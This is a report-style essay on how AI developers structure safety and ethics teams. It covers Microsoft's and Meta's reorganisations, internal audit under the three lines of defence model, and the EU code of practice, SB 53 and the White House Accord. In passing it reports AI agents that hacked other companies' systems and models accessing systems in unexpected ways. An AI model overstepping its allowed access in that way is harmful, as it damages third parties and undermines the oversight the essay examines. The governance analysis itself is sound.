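Dividing work between specialists always risks leaving something out. Engineers may think their job is to make a system accurate and reliable, and expect managers or compliance staff to consider its effects on society. The managers may assume the engineers would have mentioned any problem. An ethics adviser may notice one but have no authority over either group. Schiff and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands".

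The question "Whose job is this?" came up in the interviews by Rakova and colleagues. Responsibility can also go unclaimed when people are confident that everything is fine. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each team had its own standards. He said ethical problems rarely came up there, though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

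Reorganisations make the gaps worse. One intern had three managers in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Ethics staff without formal authority rely on colleagues who trust them, so they lose much of their influence when those colleagues move. The staff that OpenAI and Google reorganised in 2026 may face the same problem.

Generative AI adds gaps in knowledge between companies. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't know how the developer trained it, and the developer doesn't know what the business's customers ask. Deng and colleagues expect these gaps to matter more, though few of the studies they reviewed examined them.

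A company can reduce all these gaps by making one person accountable for each risk and giving that person the power to delay the product. Without that power, the appointment only determines who is blamed if something goes wrong.

### Microsoft closes its ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team tried to solve the first of these problems by helping product teams apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* broke the news that month.

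Microsoft kept its policy office, the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), but a former employee said people would read ORA's principles and not know how to apply them. The ethics and society team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine, while they could still change a product, how it could hurt someone.

In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model, and found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists and damage Microsoft's reputation. Appealing to the company's reputation is the kind of persuasion that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described.

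The memo suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to people who searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it didn't specify any.

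The best evidence about motive is a recording of the meeting after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". He declined an employee's request to reconsider. He also said that the team wasn't going away and that Microsoft was putting more of its work inside product teams, but five months later the team no longer existed. Scott now helps lead the council that would probably hear a serious dispute over a release.

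Microsoft replied that it had spent six years increasing the number of people in ORA and its product teams who were accountable for putting its principles into practice, and it praised the team's "trailblazing work". The rise in full-time responsible-AI staff later that year supports the claim about staffing. Most of the team's original 30 members had also moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

The total doesn't show whether anyone took over the team's job. Even with more policy staff writing rules and more engineers building filters, a designer may still not know how a principle applies to the screen they are working on. Microsoft could have answered the criticism by naming who would do the team's work. Other reports, such as *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), don't settle the matter because they relied on Platformer for both the news and the company's statement.

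### Meta breaks up a team and automates its reviews

In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team. According to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023), most members went to the generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said that it wanted them closer to the development of its main products and that they would keep working to prevent harm from AI.

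Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* also quotes a spokesperson who said the change would help the company "better scale". Meta had laid off some of the team's members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

The move involved the same trade-off between access and independence as the later moves at OpenAI and Google. It also left Meta without a central team to compare problems across products. Meta hasn't published evidence on whether the team's former members had more influence afterward.

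Meta planned a larger change in 2025. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments cover changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and consider issues such as privacy, harm to children and the spread of false information.

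Under the old system, a product team couldn't release a change to billions of users until human assessors approved it. Under the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements it must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk.

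Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their employer doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wanted to move quickly and maintain high quality would need to use more AI, with people checking it.

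Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complicated issues, and that it audited decisions no person had reviewed. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. They also suggested that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

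*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a fuller reply from Meta. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". Staff had written down decisions they already made repeatedly, such as rules for deleting data, so that software could apply them. The software would send a person anything it flagged or the rules didn't cover. Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

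Sherman's explanation makes the plan sound less alarming and removes some of the apparent contradiction, because a product for teenagers can involve routine decisions, such as when to delete a log file. The danger is that the software may not recognise when a decision isn't routine. If a team describes a new chatbot as a small update to messaging, the system may apply the rules for messaging, and no person would consider whether teenagers could become attached to it. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, a criticism of the plan by the privacy group EPIC, makes the related point that reviewers need to understand who will use a product and in what setting.

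In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 people in privacy and risk. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, told staff that the company needed fewer roles because it had replaced many manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process.

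By March 2026, AI did a first pass in most of Meta's risk reviews and experts checked its accuracy, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year. Its stated goal is for manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

The new system could fix some of the failures practitioners complain about. It identifies which requirements apply and checks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, so teams should get advice earlier. Meta also had to make its rules precise enough for software to apply. But fewer people now review ordinary launches without a particular rule in mind, and such reviewers are often the ones who notice new kinds of harm.

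Protti says the results are clear but gives no figures for how often the AI misses a risk, how often experts correct it, or whether users suffer fewer harms. Meta has published some comparable numbers for content moderation, where it is also replacing people with AI. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports the company's claim that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that break the rules, and find 10% more violations. Employees call the change a mess and say the systems handle nuance badly, especially in languages other than English.

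Both could be right, because a good average can hide poor results in smaller languages. Deciding whether to remove a post is also a different task from foreseeing what a new feature might do, so we can infer little about the risk reviews from these figures. The figures do show that Meta can compare an automated system's performance with people's.

### Why interviews can't settle the argument

Most of the research depends on what interviewees report, and only two of the 161 papers in the 2026 literature review used controlled experiments. An interviewee can reliably say that a review came two weeks before launch, but would have much more trouble knowing whether an earlier review would have prevented any harm.

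The people who agree to be interviewed may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with bad experiences might be more willing to talk, or more afraid to. The growing awareness of responsible AI is also hard to interpret, because employees may care more than they did in 2019, or they may have learned from training what to tell a researcher.

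Comparing companies wouldn't easily solve this. A company with riskier products may hire more safety staff and still have more accidents, which would make the staff look useless or even harmful. Companies also count incidents differently, and those that search harder will find more.

A large developer could run a better test on its own products. Microsoft, for example, could choose 200 similar low-risk projects, give a random half of them a reviewer from the first week of design, and leave the others with the usual process. After six months, staff who didn't know which projects were in which group could count the serious problems in each group. This would show whether early review is worth the money, but not whether ORA should report to a different executive.

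## What do laws, auditors and outside reviewers require of these teams?

Many companies, including banks and airlines, use a model called the three lines of defence to decide who should check whom. The first line is the people who run the business and manage the risks they create. The second line helps them manage those risks and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

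At a bank, loan officers are the first line because they decide who gets a loan. The risk department, the second line, sets limits on lending and watches for breaches. An internal auditor might pull a hundred loan files to check whether the officers kept to the limits and whether the risk department noticed when they didn't.

In this model, "internal audit" means a permanent group that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, not just a company testing its own products.

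### Which line does each function belong to?

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out how AI companies could use the model. By the definitions in Schuett (2022), *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Microsoft's teams fit roughly like this:

| Group | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams and their engineers | First | They build the product and have to manage its risks |
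| Central engineering team | Mostly second | It supplies tests and filters to product teams |
| Researchers | Usually second | They measure harms, though researchers who train models belong in the first line |
| Policy office | Second | It writes the rules and reviews product teams' work |
| None of the three functions | Third | |

Schuett would probably object to part of this. He thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. That may be true of researchers, but it poorly describes the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which has reviewed Microsoft's riskiest uses of AI since 2019.

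ORA may share some first-line responsibility. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only advises, but in the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply. If ORA can withhold approval from a launch, it is partly responsible for the result, and somebody should check its decisions too.

None of the three functions can do this impartially. Researchers would be judging their own measures, and ORA would be judging its own reviews. Schuett suggests that an ethics board such as Microsoft's Aether committee could do third-line work if it were independent of management. But Aether advises management and helped write the Responsible AI Standard, so it would be auditing its own rules.

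Microsoft has an internal audit department, and its framework for frontier models provides for internal audit. But Schuett wrote in 2022 that audit departments at big technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Smaller labs usually had no such department.

### What an internal auditor would add

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), a later paper, argues mainly that internal auditors could keep the board better informed. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. If an executive reports that a model is safe, an auditor could tell the directors how far to trust that report. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and hear from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

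At Microsoft, an auditor could recheck a sample of the products that teams had classified as low-risk, list every case in which an executive waived a requirement, and compare the safeguards that reviewers demanded with the ones that shipped. Outsiders can't currently get this information.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) calls this a governance-level audit and distinguishes it from audits of a model's abilities and of the systems around the model, such as access controls and logs. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay current for longer because lines of authority change less often. That last point may be optimistic,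 given that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reorganised in 2026.

Audits have trouble keeping up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. A yearly audit would therefore cover about three releases, and most of its findings would come too late to affect them. More frequent audits would help, but would take more of the safety staff's time.

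Schuett concedes several other drawbacks. Auditors slow work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor who found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, whatever the formal reporting lines are, and few people know both auditing and AI.

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors around the world, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it, but companies may use it because regulators and competitors do.

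The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. One survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Critics also warn that extra lines of defense can create false confidence, because each group assumes that another will catch the problem.

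Even so, a governance audit looks worth trying at a large developer. It costs little compared with training a model, and it would show how the developer handles vetoes and exceptions, which red teaming cannot show.

### What the rules require

Three sets of rules now affect how developers organise this work:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
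| Staff | Named people or bodies to oversee, manage, monitor and check serious risks | No particular team or post | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| Budget | "Appropriate" people, money, information and computing | No requirement | No requirement |
| Authority | The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products | The company decides and publishes its approach | No requirement |
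| Independent check | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | The company must describe how it uses outside assessors | An external auditor |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with a binding law | Binding | Voluntary |

All three mainly address severe risks. They would do little to help a researcher at Microsoft who wanted more time to test an image generator for stereotypes.

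### The EU code separates monitoring from research

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a way to show compliance, though following it isn't conclusive proof. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

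Commitment 8 of the safety chapter is about who is responsible for what, and it closely follows the three lines. Large companies can satisfy this part of the code by assigning four jobs:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive who doesn't run research or product development.
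- **Assurance**, meaning an independent check on all this, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body.

The separation between ownership and monitoring doesn't fit well with some arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Mia Glaese at OpenAI nor Jared Kaplan at Anthropic could do the monitoring job the code describes, because each has been responsible for both research and safety. Google's transfer of its testers to global affairs fits better, because the head of a lobbying organisation doesn't build models. Commitment 8 has no similar rule against combining monitoring with lobbying.

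OpenAI and Anthropic may still be following the code. Either may have given the monitoring job to a different executive, and a company can choose another structure if it can show that the structure suits its organisation.

Under the code, the company's leadership has to make sure that the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information and computing power matter because testers can't do their jobs if they can't run the model. But the code sets no minimum, so if a developer spent 1% of its computing power on safety tests, a regulator who objected would have to argue that this wasn't "appropriate" for the risks.

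Commitment 8 doesn't give anyone on the safety staff a veto. Elsewhere in the code, developers promise to decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, but executives can make that decision. Staff who disagree get some support from the code's examples of a healthy risk culture, which include letting people challenge decisions and not retaliating against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

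### How the EU enforces it

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and require developers to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the limit on fines is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €3 billion on a turnover of €100 billion. The European Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model, but it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

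The AI Office soon used some of its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

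No developer appears to have been penalised for how it organises its safety staff. Employees may benefit sooner from the AI Office's new whistleblower tool, which lets them report possible violations securely without going through their managers.

### SB 53 makes companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the "internal governance practices" that make sure the company carries out the rest.

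That leaves the structure almost entirely to the company, which could give the work to one person or a hundred and put them under research or public policy. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as a limited regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

Disclosure has more force when the law requires a company to do what it discloses. If a developer's framework promised that an advisory group would review every frontier model, and executives skipped a review, the company would be breaking the law. It would break the law again if it knowingly and falsely told the public that it was following the framework. A safety researcher who objected could cite a legal duty, not just a company policy.

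SB 53 still lets the company change the promise if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good. It would not have stopped Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that lets executives "or their delegates" approve a model has less to violate than one that names the person who must approve it.

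SB 53 also creates work for safety staff. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The law sets no budget for this work, so a company could give it to a team that is already busy.

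The whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These quarterly reports give safety staff a way to reach the board that the framework rules don't provide.

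But SB 53's protection is narrow. A tester who studies biological weapons should qualify, while a product designer who discovers the same danger might not. A researcher who finds that a hiring tool discriminates would have to rely on other laws, because discrimination falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation, are also small compared with the EU's.

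### The White House Accord brings in outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. Microsoft was not among them. The Accord is voluntary and originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to these, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
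|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying |

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That is a reasonable priority after a year in which several developers' models hacked real systems.

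The commitment to form a team may change little at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which already have people doing this work and could presumably name them as the team. Hiring an auditor may matter more, but the deadlines don't specify what the audit must cover. An auditor might only test whether a model can break into a network, without examining whether anyone at the company ignored earlier warnings that it could.

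Auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes. A company that hires one on 31 December would give the auditor a month before the board committee's target date, barely enough time to read the documents. At its first meeting, the committee will probably depend on what management tells it, although auditors are supposed to prevent that dependence.

Schuett recommends using both an internal audit team and an external auditor. External auditors are more independent, but they see the company for a limited time and may not get its most sensitive information. It would help if the board committee, rather than the executives whose work is under review, chose the external auditor and decided whether to keep them.

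### What outside ratings can't see

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. One area, governance and accountability, includes a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+.

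Ratings like this make companies easier to compare and give them a reason to publish their policies. But a rater can't tell whether the last person to use a highly rated whistleblowing policy was later passed over for promotion, how much computing power the safety team asked for and didn't get, or how often an executive overruled that team. Ratings also go out of date, and that edition came out before the 2026 reorganisations at OpenAI and Google.

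Raters could ask each company how many times its safety staff requested a delay in the past year and how many of those requests it granted. A refusal to answer would be informative, and an auditor could check the numbers from companies that answered.

### Should the law prescribe a structure?

Microsoft assesses thousands of releases a year and needs people who understand each product group. A lab with one main model might do better with a small team that works beside the people training it. A law that required both to organise these teams the same way would probably suit neither, and it could stop them from fixing an arrangement that had failed.

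A mandated team may also exist in name only. When OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed, both were describing roughly the same people. If a law had required such a team, the dispute would have become a legal one, and OpenAI could have tried to win it by giving the group a name and a leader. Schuett mentions a similar worry about audits, that being seen to have one can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than whether the audit has any substance.

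These are good reasons for the law not to prescribe how companies organise their teams, but regulators can't rely only on results, because a company could have terrible safety practices for years without causing a rare catastrophe. Schuett thinks regulation will eventually be necessary and may need to include internal audit. He notes that in other industries the law often states the general requirement and leaves the details to guidance that is easier to update.

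It would be better for laws to regulate powers and records than how teams are organized. A law could require each developer to name someone who can delay a release, to tell the board in writing whenever an executive overrules that person, and to show auditors the record. This would work whether the person worked in research, policy or engineering. Executives could still appoint someone who never objects, so auditors would also need to look for test results that showed serious problems but led to no objection.
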